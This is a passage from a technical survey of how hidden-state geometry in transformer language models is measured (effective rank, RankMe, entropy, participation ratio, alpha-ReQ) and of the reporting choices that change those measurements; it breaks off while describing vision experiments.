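# Hidden-State Geometry in Transformer Language Models: Effective Rank, Isotropy and Norm as Diagnostics Across Layers

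## Hidden states and the matrices that are measured

A transformer language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Each layer computes a new version of that vector, called a hidden state. The hidden states of many tokens form a cloud of points in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. Researchers who study hidden-state geometry examine whether this cloud fills the space or lies mostly along a few directions, how far it is from the origin, and whether a few points account for most of its spread.

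Measuring the shape of a model's hidden states requires no labels, only one run of the model over ordinary text and some linear algebra. Researchers who trained image models without labels used such measures as an easy substitute for testing. People who work on language models have since used them to choose a layer, monitor a training run, compare models and judge a single response. Whether the measures are reliable for these uses depends first on which vectors go into the calculation.

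### One token's path through the model

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measures in detail the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Our example follows the token "froze" through this model in the text "The river froze", assuming one token per word.

The model first looks up the vector for "froze" in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. At this point, the vector does not depend on the surrounding words.

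Each layer then does two things. An attention block compares the token with itself and with the tokens before it, and gathers information from the ones it weights most heavily. The model is "decoder-only", which in practice means that no token can draw on later ones: "froze" can use "river", but "river" can never use "froze". After that a feed-forward block, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. The model adds each block's output to what is already there, which *CoRect* (2026) writes as

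$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + u_l$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a_l$ the attention output and $u_l$ the feed-forward output. This running sum is the residual stream. By the end of Qwen3-0.6B, the vector for "froze" is its embedding plus 56 added vectors.

Because each block adds its output to the hidden state, the state after layer 14 contains the outputs of all earlier blocks as well as layer 14's own, except where a later block cancelled them. One very large vector added near the start can therefore dominate layer-by-layer measurements for most of the network. Isolating a single layer's effect requires subtracting the hidden state before it from the one after it, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) defines a layer's contribution as this difference.

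Layer normalisation takes one token's vector, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In the now-standard "pre-norm" design, each block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, but the stream itself is not normalised, so it can keep growing. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that the stream's length is unbounded in pre-norm models but bounded in older post-norm models, which normalise the stream itself.

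After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then samples the next token from them (*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, 2025).

### From a layer to a matrix

A text of 200 tokens produces 200 hidden-state vectors at each layer of the model. Stacking the vectors from one layer as rows gives a prompt-level matrix, with one row per token. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like the distances between tokens are in each such matrix, and reports 818,904 valid measurements across its models, texts and layers. The rows can also represent tokens that the model itself generated, as in *Reasoning emerges from constrained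 inference manifolds in large language models* (2026), which uses responses of up to 15,000 tokens.

A dataset-level matrix has one row per text, so it shows how differently the model represents whole texts, whereas a prompt-level matrix shows how differently it represents the tokens within one text. If every text produced the same varied set of token vectors, the rows of each prompt-level matrix would vary, but averaging the tokens of each text would make all the rows of the dataset-level matrix identical. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes the same entropy on both matrices and reports the results separately as prompt entropy and dataset entropy. Wang pools every token of 256 texts into one matrix of about 31,000 rows, which mixes variation within texts with variation between them.

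A matrix with one row per text requires reducing each text's token vectors to a single vector. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last token's vector, for good reasons. The last token is the only position that can draw on the entire text, its final-layer vector directly determines the next-token prediction, and downstream applications often take that vector as input.

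The measurement then depends on which token comes last. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by making every text end in a full stop, then repeating the analysis on the fourth token from the end, which varies. If the last tokens are identical and the model adds no position vectors at the embedding layer, all rows of that layer's matrix are the same, so any spread at later layers must have come from context. Some of the spread comes from differences between the words themselves when the measured token varies.

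Skean and colleagues average over all the tokens instead. This removes the dependence on one word, but it gives early tokens, whose hidden states depend on almost none of the text, the same weight as late ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages only the last eight. None of these choices has been shown to be right in general, so it is sensible to compute more than one, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) does by reporting layer updates both at the final token and averaged over the prompt.

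### Centring, singular values and eigenvalues

Real hidden-state matrices have a thousand columns or more, but a toy example with four tokens and two coordinates is enough to show the relevant properties. Its rows are (2, 5), (−2, 5), (0, 6) and (0, 4).

The average row is (0, 5). Centring subtracts it from every row, which leaves (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). This shifts the cloud of points to the origin without changing its shape.

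The singular value decomposition factors the matrix as $X = USV^\top$. The first column of $V$ is the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length, and each later column is the direction with the largest total among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values, which are the square roots of these totals, and the columns of $U$ show how much each row contributes along each direction. For the centred toy, the first direction is horizontal, with total squared length 4 + 4 = 8 and singular value √8, about 2.83. The second is vertical, with singular value √2, about 1.41. Only the first two tokens have non-zero entries in the first column of $U$, since the other two have no horizontal component.

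Many papers start from the covariance matrix, $X^\top X / N$ for a centred matrix with $N$ rows. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the same directions. Each is a squared singular value divided by $N$, here 8/4 = 2 and 2/4 = 0.5. Some authors divide by $N-1$ instead, which changes every eigenvalue by the same factor but not its share of the total. Skean and colleagues use the Gram matrix $XX^\top$, a table of dot products between rows, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $X^\top X$. The spectrum is the ordered list of singular values or of their squares.

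So the two versions carry the same information. They do not give the same summary, because squaring makes large values count for more. Centring changes the summary again:

| Toy matrix | Singular values | Their shares | Squares | Their shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10.10 and 2.83 | 78% and 22% | 102 and 8 | 93% and 7% |
| Centred | 2.83 and 1.41 | 67% and 33% | 8 and 2 | 80% and 20% |

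The leading direction holds anywhere from 67% to 93% of the total, depending on two choices that a methods section can easily omit. The vertical direction leads before centring, because all four tokens share a large vertical offset, and the horizontal direction leads afterwards. The mean adds a rank-one term to $X^\top X$, equal to $N$ times the outer product of the mean with itself.

Wang points out that hidden states in language models have large means, so the effect seen in the toy example also applies to real models. The original definition of RankMe, a label-free quality score computed from singular values, leaves the matrix uncentred. On the final layer of Qwen3-0.6B, Wang obtained 771 without centring and 823 with it. This gap matters because it is not constant. When Wang fine-tuned the model three times with too high a learning rate, centred RankMe fell in every run, but uncentred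 RankMe rose in two of them, so in those two runs the measures would have led to opposite conclusions about the same hidden states.

The choice of which mean to subtract also matters. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds* subtracts each response's own mean at each layer, which removes anything shared by all of that response's hidden states, including any offset that separates it from other responses.

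With a matrix and its spectrum in hand, the measures come down to five questions:

- Effective rank, and RankMe as its use for scoring quality: how many directions do the rows use?
- Alpha-ReQ: how quickly do the eigenvalues fall from the largest to the smallest?
- Coherence: do a few rows or coordinates carry the leading directions?
- Isotropy: do the vectors point evenly in every direction?
- Activation norm: how long are the vectors?

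### What to report with a reading

Another group can reproduce a hidden-state measurement only if the original report states where in the layer the vectors were taken, how the layers were numbered, whether the vectors came from before or after the final normalisation, whether they were rescaled, whether the first token was kept, what text and numerical precision were used, and how many rows the matrix had. Several of these details can change the result by more than the effect under study.

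*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) records activations at two points in the layer, the output of the full layer and the output of the attention block before the model adds it to the residual stream. The full-layer output is the accumulated state, while the attention output is only an increment to it. Both are matrices of the same shape, with one row per token, and a reader who confused them could not tell from the numbers.

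The same layer number can refer to different states in different papers. Much of this research uses Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns hidden states as a sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page, the sequence holds the embedding output, if the model has an embedding layer, plus one entry per layer. A model with 28 layers thus gives 29 entries, and entry 0 is the embedding output. Wang uses these entry numbers, so "layer 14" means the state after the fourteenth layer. Tsatsos drops the embedding output and numbers the layers from 0, so "layer 14" means the state after the fifteenth.

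The last entry is harder to interpret because some models have already normalised it. The Transformers documentation describes the entries as the outputs of each layer, but cautions that the last one may not match the model's separately returned last hidden state, because some models normalise or otherwise process that state. Tsatsos found in the source code (version 5.19.0) that for Llama and Qwen2, every entry up to the second-to-last layer is the raw stream, while the last has been through the final normalisation. Wang confirmed the same for Qwen3. vLLM, a library for running models quickly, returns last-layer states without the output normalisation, according to its *Hidden State Extraction* page. The two libraries can therefore return different last-layer vectors for the same Qwen3 model. A curve drawn from Transformers output may also jump at its final point because of the normalisation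 rather than the last layer's computation. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models (2026)* avoids this problem by excluding the last layer, and it also excludes the embedding output.

Normalising hidden states makes little difference for some purposes but can greatly change their spectrum. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* tested probes, simple linear maps that recover a sentence's grammatical structure from hidden states, on both raw and layer-normalised vectors. The best score was 0.7755 on the raw vectors and 0.7741 on the normalised ones. In the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that one direction held 99.5% of the variance after layer 14 because of massive activations, which are coordinates far larger than all the others. Effective rank computed from eigenvalues was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, and rescaling every token's vector to the same length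 raised it to 309. On the last layer, the same rescaling only changed effective rank from 192.9 to 192.2, as expected for vectors that had just come out of the final normalisation.

Massive activations usually occur at the first token, so a study should state whether it includes that token. Because the first token can attend only to itself, a special start token placed before every text has the same hidden state at a given layer in all of them. A prompt-level matrix then contains one row with an enormous norm, a pooled matrix contains that row hundreds of times, and a last-token matrix doesn't contain it. In a matrix of token averages, the enormous vector enters every row, divided by the length of the text. If the texts differ in length, the leading direction of the centred matrix may therefore reflect little more than text length. Tsatsos used prompts with no start token and averaged only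 the hidden states at the end of each prompt.

Padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, needs the same care. Wang used 256 texts of up to 256 tokens. Fully padded, they would fill 65,536 rows, more than half of them filler, because the texts contained only about 31,000 real tokens. Wang removed the padding with a mask. Tsatsos put the padding on the left so that the last positions held actual words. Two defaults also need checking for generated text. vLLM saves hidden states only for the prompt's tokens unless configured otherwise, and Hugging Face warns that when a model reuses cached computations, its last hidden state covers only the final position.

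Li and colleagues used web pages from FineWeb as input text, while Skean and colleagues used WikiText for their layer-by-layer curves. Wang used held-out examples from an instruction dataset, tokenising them once and reusing them at every measurement so that any change in the measurements had to come from the model. Li and colleagues report that the trends they saw during training held across datasets, text lengths and sample counts, but this does not justify comparing a level measured on WikiText with one measured on web pages.

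Numerical precision matters because spectra have long tails of small values. Models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose representable values are 4 apart near 1,000. This spacing is a problem when one coordinate is huge and the differences of interest are small. Wang took the activations in bfloat16 and accumulated the sums in 64-bit arithmetic, which limits rounding error in the sums but cannot restore digits that the model never computed. Tsatsos loaded the 32-billion-parameter models with 4-bit weights to fit them in memory and the smaller models with 16-bit weights, so comparisons between those sizes also involve a change in precision.

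Finally, the number of rows limits how many directions a matrix can fill. A matrix cannot have more non-zero singular values than the smaller of its row and column counts, and centring a matrix with fewer rows than columns lowers this limit by one. In a model with 4,096-number vectors, a 40-token prompt can therefore fill at most 39 directions after centring, and a 400-token prompt at most 399, however rich the model's representations are. Wang's pooled matrix had about thirty rows for every column. With only one row for each of the 256 texts, it could have filled at most 255 of the 1,024 available directions.

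## Effective rank: how many directions a layer uses

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It is close to useless for counting the directions a layer uses, because almost every direction in real hidden states carries a little variance. Wang damaged Qwen3-0.6B by fine-tuning it repeatedly on the same eight examples. The model's loss on held-out text ended 75% above that of a healthy run, but the covariance matrix of its hidden states kept full numerical rank throughout.

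Rounding adds to the problem, since it can turn a singular value of zero into a tiny positive one. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual fix, which is to count only singular values above a threshold. For 32-bit numbers, a typical threshold is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times 10⁻⁷. But if the threshold falls between two nearly equal singular values, only the larger one is counted.

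### From a whole number to a soft count

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a measure of rank that can take fractional values. Many problems in signal processing involve adjusting parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient descent cannot minimize ordinary rank directly because it changes only in whole-number jumps.

The calculation starts by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares that add up to one:

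$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Shares that add up to one have a Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where a share of zero contributes nothing. The entropy is 0 if one direction holds everything and $\log n$ if $n$ directions hold equal shares. Taking the exponential turns $\log n$ back into $n$:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

A matrix with five equal singular values and no others therefore has an effective rank of exactly 5. For unequal values, Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on effective dimensionality, describes this kind of number as how many orthogonal dimensions of equal variance would match the structure of the data. An effective rank of 190 means that the spectrum is as evenly spread as 190 equal values would be, not that the layer uses 190 directions and ignores the rest.

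Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and reaches the exact rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. In their example, a 4×4 matrix with an adjustable correlation between its rows, both ranks are 4 when there is no correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives an effective rank of 1.49, while the exact rank is still 4.

They also proved that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or rotating it leaves the effective rank unchanged. A layer can therefore double the length of every hidden state, or rotate them all together, without changing it. Rescaling tokens or coordinates by different amounts can change the effective rank. The learned scale in a normalisation layer rescales coordinates in this way.

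The effective rank of a layer can differ depending on whether it is computed from the hidden-state matrix or from the covariance matrix of the same states. The first calculation normalises singular values, while the second normalises eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values of the centred hidden-state matrix. Both follow the 2007 definition, which Roy and Vetterli state for a general matrix and illustrate with the covariance matrix of two correlated Gaussian variables.

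Interpreting effective rank as a number of significant dimensions favours computing it from eigenvalues, at least for hidden states. This interpretation rests on a 1960 result by the information theorist L. L. Campbell. Suppose $R$ independent random vectors have variances $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_M$ along $M$ directions. All products of their coordinates, one from each vector, form a vector with $M^R$ dimensions. As $R$ grows, about (effective rank)$^R$ of these dimensions are enough to approximate it with vanishing error, so the effective rank is the average number of significant dimensions per original vector. The argument uses each direction's share of the variance, and for hidden states these variances are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix.

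### One spectrum, five answers

Four soft counts are in common use. RankMe is the singular-value version, which Garrido and colleagues compute on the uncentred matrix after adding a tiny constant to each share. Matrix entropy is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version. The participation ratio and the stable rank also use eigenvalues, but no logarithms:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

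Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1. They sum to 13, so the first has a 77% share and the others have 7.7% each. The entropy of these shares is 0.794, and its exponential is 2.21. The squared values are 100, 1, 1 and 1, so the first has a 97% share and the others have just under 1% each. The entropy of these shares is 0.164, and its exponential is 1.18. The participation ratio is 103² / 10,003, or 1.06, and the stable rank is 103 / 100, or 1.03.

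| Measure | Singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 | The same plus 100 values of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 104 |
| Effective rank from singular values (RankMe) | 2.21 | 23.0 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.04 |

In the last column, the hundred extra directions together hold less than 1% of the variance, but they raise RankMe tenfold while barely changing the other soft counts. RankMe does not square the singular values, which makes it less sensitive to one dominant direction but more sensitive to a long tail of directions with small singular values, where rounding error and sampling noise also collect.

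The eigenvalue measures belong to one family. Write $q_i$ for the share of eigenvalue $i$. The exponential of the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's with an adjustable order $\alpha$, is

$$D_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i q_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues, so it gives the exact rank. As the order approaches 1, the formula becomes the eigenvalue version of effective rank. Order 2 gives the participation ratio, and infinite order gives the stable rank. Higher orders put more weight on the largest eigenvalues, so the value never increases as the order rises. *Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Kuznetsov, Butakov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that rank, effective rank and NESum form such a family. NESum is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is the stable rank.

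Skean and colleagues define matrix entropy with the order as a parameter, which they mostly set to 1. They note that order 2 is easier to compute because it needs no eigenvalue decomposition. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix.

RankMe starts from different shares, so it has no order of its own in the eigenvalue family. It still has a fixed place in the ranking. Order ½ on the eigenvalues works out as the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, here 169 / 103, or 1.64. That is also the order-2 value for the singular-value shares. RankMe is the order-1 value for those same shares, so it cannot be lower. For any one matrix, with the same centring throughout:

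stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank from eigenvalues ≤ RankMe ≤ exact rank

All five are equal if the non-zero singular values are equal, and otherwise they differ.

This ordering contradicts Theorem 1 of Skean and colleagues, which states that effective rank is at most the exponential of matrix entropy, so that a large effective rank implies a high entropy. In their proof, they compute effective rank from singular values and entropy from eigenvalues, with each list normalised to sum to one. They then assume that each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value, which no longer holds after normalisation. In the example, the square of the leading singular-value share is 0.59, while the leading eigenvalue share is 0.97. The inequality runs the other way, since the effective rank is 2.21 and the exponential of the entropy is 1.18. Computing both sides from eigenvalues would not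 fix the theorem, because they would then be the same quantity.

The error does not affect their entropy curves, which they computed directly, but it invalidates the link they claimed from RankMe to entropy. RankMe can be high when matrix entropy is almost zero. After layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B, the eigenvalue effective rank is 1.06, which corresponds to a matrix entropy of about 0.06, yet Wang measured a centred RankMe of 121 on the same states.

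### The same name for different numbers

Two groups compute RankMe differently. Garrido and colleagues normalise singular values. Li and colleagues cite them for the measure, but normalise the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix and assume centred features. RankMe values from the two groups are therefore not comparable. Comparing trends also requires care, because one version can rise while the other falls.

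Recent papers use "effective rank" for three different quantities, so the term alone doesn't identify which one was computed. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) normalises the singular values of each batch of activations and averages the results over batches. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) normalises covariance eigenvalues instead. Both cite Roy and Vetterli for the formula. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026), a statistics paper, uses its symbol for effective rank to mean the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, and reports the entropy version separately as "entropy effective rank".

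Wang's measurements on Qwen3-0.6B show roughly how large the differences are. The stable ranks below are calculated from the share of variance that Wang reports for the leading direction. All three columns use centred states.

| Hidden states | Stable rank | Effective rank from eigenvalues | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 14, raw | 1.01 | 1.06 | 121 |
| After layer 14, every token rescaled to the same length | 17 | 309 | 782 |
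| Last layer, raw | 7.5 | 193 | 823 |
| Last layer, every token rescaled to the same length | 7.6 | 192 | 818 |

On the raw states after layer 14, the eigenvalue version is already at its minimum, so it could not show a collapse there. RankMe can still rise or fall.

The rescaled rows are more troubling because the choice of measure determines which layer uses more directions. By the eigenvalue version, the middle layer uses many more than the last one (309 against 192), and stable rank is also higher for the middle layer. By RankMe, the middle layer uses slightly fewer (782 against 818). The likely reason is that the last layer has both a stronger leading direction and a flatter tail, which the measures weight differently.

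A gap can also have causes other than massive activations. Zanmin Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (unrelated to the Qwen3 study), trained a non-transformer language model with a single recurrent layer that updates one vector of 2,496 numbers at every token. Over about 16,000 of these vectors, the stable rank was 40 and the participation ratio was 398. Capturing 90% of the variance took 1,131 directions.

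These figures are consistent with one another. A stable rank of 40 means that the largest direction holds 2.5% of the variance, but it doesn't show how the rest is divided among the other 2,495. The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum but gives more weight to the largest directions. Counting up to 90% of the variance includes hundreds of small directions. The choice of measure can therefore support a claim that the model's state is low-dimensional (40) or high-dimensional (1,131). The stable rank also depends on centring. The states share a mean vector of length 107, and a typical state has length 132, so the stable rank would be below 2 without centring.

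### RankMe as a score for image models

Effective rank became a quality score in image research. Garrido and colleagues studied joint-embedding models, which learn without labels by producing similar vectors for two altered versions of the same picture. Their training loss is a poor guide to their quality, so developers had been choosing settings by testing on labelled images. These models also characteristically fail when their vectors collapse onto a few directions.

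The theoretical case for RankMe concerns linear classifiers, which multiply the vectors by a weight matrix and add a constant. The rank of the output can exceed the rank of the vectors by at most one. By a theorem of Eckart and Young, the squared error of approximating a matrix of targets with one of lower rank is at least the sum of the squares of the singular values that the approximation leaves out. Vectors that span too few directions therefore cannot fit a task with many classes, whatever the weights. Under this argument, raising the rank further does not help once it exceeds the number of classes.

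Having enough directions does not ensure that they separate the right things. Also, the theorem concerns exact rank, and effective rank is only a proxy for it. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction along which the hidden states vary little, so a low effective rank makes fitting harder but not impossible.

Garrido and colleagues tested 110 ResNet-50 image models on 11 datasets. The models were trained with five methods (SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO). They computed RankMe from 25,600 images per model, which takes a couple of minutes. Among models trained with the same method, those with higher RankMe tended to be more accurate, most clearly for DINO. They then chose training settings by taking the run with the highest RankMe. On average, accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower than when they chose settings using ImageNet labels.

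High rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance in these experiments. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, the best VICReg run did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues also warn against using RankMe to compare different methods, because rank is only one of the things that affect performance. This evidence does not support using effective rank to compare language models from different developers.

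Two more details limit how far the result applies to language models. Garrido and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between RankMe and the threshold-based rank, so the choice of estimator hardly mattered for their image models, but it can matter a great deal for a matrix with a dominant direction and a long tail. They also computed RankMe on the output of a projector, an extra network that developers discard after training, to predict the quality of the layer before it. Language models have no projector, so researchers who apply RankMe to hidden states are measuring a different part of the system.

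Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected in *LiDAR* that representations can easily vary without carrying information. A random network can have a high effective rank, and a simple linear map can give the covariance almost any spectrum. Some training objectives explicitly reward spread, so they may increase variance without adding information.

Their alternative treats each original image as a class whose members are several altered versions of it. It computes one covariance matrix for the differences between class averages and another for the differences within classes. It then multiplies the first matrix on both sides by the inverse square root of the second, and computes the effective rank from the eigenvalues of the result. A direction along which only altered versions of the same image differ contributes little to this rank.

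The test used I-JEPA, a method that trains a model to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. The rank of the representation rose sharply early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from where rank was highest. Thilak and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare rankings of trained models. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. When they varied one setting at a time, τ with the ranking by measured accuracy was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.82 for LiDAR. For one of those settings, the size of the hidden regions, it was 0.29 for RankMe and 0.79 for LiDAR.

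But RankMe computed on altered images, like those used in training, reached 0.75 overall. Most of LiDAR's advantage over the original RankMe therefore came from a change of input that RankMe can also use. When Thilak and colleagues varied all the settings at random, this augmented RankMe scored 0.90, against 0.84 for LiDAR and 0.83 for the original. These results are for the "student", one of I-JEPA's two encoders. On the other encoder, LiDAR was slightly ahead in the random search. The choice of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two formulas.

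LiDAR needs altered versions of each input, which are harder to make for text than for images. Skean and colleagues made them by splitting words and inserting, deleting or swapping characters. These edits resemble typing errors and may not be a fair equivalent of cropping a photograph.

Neither score has become a general standard. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) reports that a measure of the point cloud's shape tracked downstream performance better than RankMe did in tests on financial data, user behaviour and recommendation systems.

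### How many rows a rank estimate needs

The effective rank of a pooled matrix does not separate variety within texts from variety between them. For texts of equal length, the covariance of their pooled tokens is the average covariance within texts plus the covariance of the text averages. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* points out that effective ranks do not add up in this way. Roy and Vetterli's results imply that the eigenvalue version of effective rank for the pooled matrix cannot exceed the sum of its values for the two parts.

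The cap that the number of rows puts on exact rank holds for all the soft counts too, and a small sample biases them well below it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation for the participation ratio:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{rows}} + \frac{1}{\text{columns}} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

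It assumes centred data, rows and columns of uniform length, and large values for all three quantities on the right-hand side. The column term matters for brain recordings because they capture only a few of the neurons. In a language model every coordinate is available, so only the row term needs correcting.

Suppose the true participation ratio is 100. The formula gives about 29 with 40 rows, 80 with 400 rows, and 98 with 4,000 rows. The estimate for a 400-row prompt would be nearly three times that for a 40-row prompt, even if the true ratio were the same for both.

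The bias comes from pairing rows with themselves. The denominator of the participation ratio amounts to an average of squared dot products over all pairs of rows, and a row's dot product with itself is large regardless of the other rows. When there are few rows, these self-pairs make up a large part of the total. Chun and colleagues remove them by averaging only over combinations of different rows, and do the same for columns. On noisy artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, their estimator recovered the right value from small samples, apart from a slight bias in the smallest.

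They also tested the correction on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The uncorrected participation ratio depended on how many sentences they used, while the corrected one hardly did. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer. It preserved the overall profile across layers but hid some of the finer features. So with a small sample, comparing layers on one fixed set of texts is much more reliable than estimating the ratio's actual value.

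*The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) gives the leading term of the bias in the eigenvalue version of effective rank when the true spectrum is flat. With $r$ equal directions and $K$ independent samples, the estimate is too low by about $(r^2 - 1)/(2K)$, roughly half the shortfall of the participation ratio. For 100 directions and 400 samples, the estimate is about 87.5. Keeping the error under 5% takes about ten samples per direction. The formula fails when samples are scarce, and with 40 samples for 100 directions it gives a negative rank. For uneven spectra, the bias depends on the whole spectrum.

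Garrido and colleagues found that, for vectors of 2,048 numbers, RankMe reached more than 95% of its final value with 10,000 images, or about five rows per column. It settled more slowly than the threshold-based rank. By the standard of five rows per column, Wang's pooled matrix has plenty of rows, but a matrix with one row for each of a few hundred texts has too few.

Prompt-level matrices are harder to correct because the estimator of Chun and colleagues assumes that rows are independent draws, while neighbouring tokens in a text are strongly dependent. Cutting every prompt to the same number of tokens is a cruder remedy, but it prevents differences between prompts that come only from row count.

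Noise can instead raise the estimate. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines matrices in which each row is a token's hidden state averaged over many contexts. Because the number of contexts is limited, each row contains some error, spread about equally over all directions, which raises the participation ratio. The error is larger in models whose token representations change more with context, and these tend to be better models. A better model could therefore appear to use more directions only because its averages are noisier.

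*Through the Looking Glass* corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves, averaging each half separately, and computing the participation ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, leaving only the variation the halves share. Chun and colleagues use the same idea for noisy recordings, where two repetitions of each measurement are enough.

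## Alpha-ReQ and coherence: how fast variance falls off and whether a few rows dominate

Two layers can have the same effective rank even if the eigenvalues of one decay steadily while those of the other stay nearly flat and then drop sharply. Alpha-ReQ summarizes the rate of decay in a single number. Like effective rank, it depends only on the spectrum. Coherence depends only on the singular vectors, which show whether a few rows account for most of the variance along a direction.

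### The power law and its exponent

Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ* (2022), start from the observation that the covariance eigenvalues of many trained networks roughly follow a power law:

$$\lambda_k = c\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here $k$ is an eigenvalue's place in the ordered list and $c$ is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \lambda_k = \log c - \alpha \log k$$

which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. To estimate the exponent, they plot the eigenvalues against their ranks on logarithmic axes and fit a line by least squares. Doubling the length of every vector moves the line up without tilting it, so the exponent doesn't depend on scale. Fitting singular values instead of eigenvalues halves the exponent, since each singular value is proportional to the square root of an eigenvalue.

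For an exact power law over 1,000 dimensions, the exponent fixes everything else about the spectrum's shape:

| Exponent | Variance in the top direction | Variance in the top ten | Effective rank from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 8% | 787 |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 180 |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 5 |

If every layer followed an exact power law, alpha-ReQ would give no information beyond effective rank when comparing layers of the same width. It is more clearly useful for comparing models of different widths, because effective rank changes with width even when the exponent doesn't. At exponent 1, for example, going from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions raises the effective rank from 180 to about 425. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses power-law exponents to compare models of different widths, but it measures activations inside the feed-forward blocks,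 not the residual stream.

### Why the exponent should be near 1

The target value comes from neuroscience. In recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice and macaques, the variance along the $n$th direction falls roughly as $1/n$. Animals use this region for many tasks, so Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that a general-purpose artificial representation might have a similar spectrum. They also cite a theorem about linear regression with infinitely many Gaussian features. If the features have a power-law spectrum, a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well only when the exponent is 1, up to logarithmic factors.

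Agrawal and colleagues prove two theorems about linear regression on the vectors of a network with finitely many features, as real networks have. One shows that training time grows as $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Gradient descent reduces the error along each direction at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue determines how long training takes. With 1,000 examples, $N^\alpha$ is 1,000 when $\alpha = 1$ and a million when $\alpha = 2$.

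The other theorem gives an upper bound on the error on new data, proportional to the share of variance beyond a certain rank. The bound is looser when the exponent is low, because more of the variance lies beyond that rank. With 1,000 dimensions and a cut after rank 100, the share is 70% at exponent 0.5, 31% at exponent 1 and 0.5% at exponent 2.

Together, the two theorems suggest that an exponent can be too high or too low, but neither singles out an exponent of 1, and a looser upper bound doesn't mean the actual error is larger. The training-time result also matters less in practice, because linear regression can be solved directly, without gradient descent.

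### What the vision experiments found

Agrawal and colleagues tested nine networks trained on ImageNet: three VGG networks, three ResNets and three vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They computed the exponent at several depths in each network and trained a linear classifier on the same vectors. The classifiers had to recognise objects in the STL10 dataset and indoor scenes in MIT67.

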